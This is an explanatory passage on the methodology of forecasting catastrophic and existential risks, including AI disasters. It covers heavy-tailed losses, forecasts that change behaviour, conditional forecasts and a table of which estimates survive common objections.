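Exceedance probabilities can be estimated even when the average loss is infinite. Even with a shape of 2, one of these events has exactly a 10% chance of costing more than $100 billion. A forecaster with a heavy-tailed model should therefore give the probabilities of exceeding stated thresholds, and give an average loss only with the maximum loss used to calculate it.

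### Forecasts that change the risk

People respond to hazard estimates, even when the hazard itself, such as an earthquake, does not. False confidence can lead to deaths, as it did behind Kamaishi's breakwater in the 2011 tsunami. Beard and colleagues point out that assessing a threat to humanity can reduce it by making people take it more seriously. Most such assessments assume that people will keep reducing the risk about as much as they do now. Beard and colleagues suspect that this assumption usually makes the estimates too high, although economic development can make the world more fragile.

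Both kinds of response can make a published forecast wrong. Suppose the true risk of some AI disaster is 12% minus half of whatever risk a respected institute publishes. If the institute publishes 12%, developers add safeguards and the risk falls to 6%. If it publishes 2%, they take less care and the risk rises to 11%. Only a forecast of 8% would be right. To find that figure in practice, the institute would have to know how developers and governments respond to forecasts, which is at least as hard to predict as the disaster.

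Publishing a separate forecast for each response is easier. The survey of 272 specialists did this by asking about the risk with and without new safeguards. Conditional forecasts also make later checks fairer. If a forecaster gives a 10% risk without a safeguard and 3% with it, and developers adopt the safeguard, only the 3% should count in the forecaster's record.

### Which numbers survive the objections

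None of these objections rules out every estimate, but most of them rule out a particular kind.

| Objection | Estimate it rules out | What remains possible, with a wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers adapt | Fixed probabilities for each type of attack | The worst attack under given defenses, with a separate estimate of attempts |
| Rates change | A long-term risk calculated from one year's rate | A forecast for the next year or two, with its assumed growth |
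| The argument may be flawed | A very small risk supported by a single argument | A higher figure that includes the chance of a flaw |
| Extinction leaves no record | At most, a rate inferred from survival alone | Estimates built from causes |
| The average loss may be infinite | An average loss with no maximum | The probability of exceeding a stated threshold |
| Forecasts change behavior | A single forecast that ignores how people respond | A forecast for each response |

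Another limit, which Carpenter and colleagues stress, is that any total built from a list of events leaves out the events nobody has imagined.

Unaided forecasts face the same problems. Someone who puts p(doom) at 10% after a few minutes' thought has also made assumptions about how attackers will adapt and how fast the danger will grow, but has not written them down. Replacing the number with a word doesn't help, because a developer that calls a risk "very unlikely" could be relying on a flawed argument just as easily as one that puts it at one in a million.

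One disadvantage of formal models is that their detail can make them seem better supported by evidence than they are. The Department of Homeland Security's smallpox model tracked every route by which the disease could spread, although nobody had the data to support that much detail, and the National Academies called its precision illusory. A forecaster who gives a round number from intuition is less likely to mislead people in this way.

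A government that lets a company release a new AI model accepts some level of risk, even if it refuses to estimate that risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities because they have nothing better.
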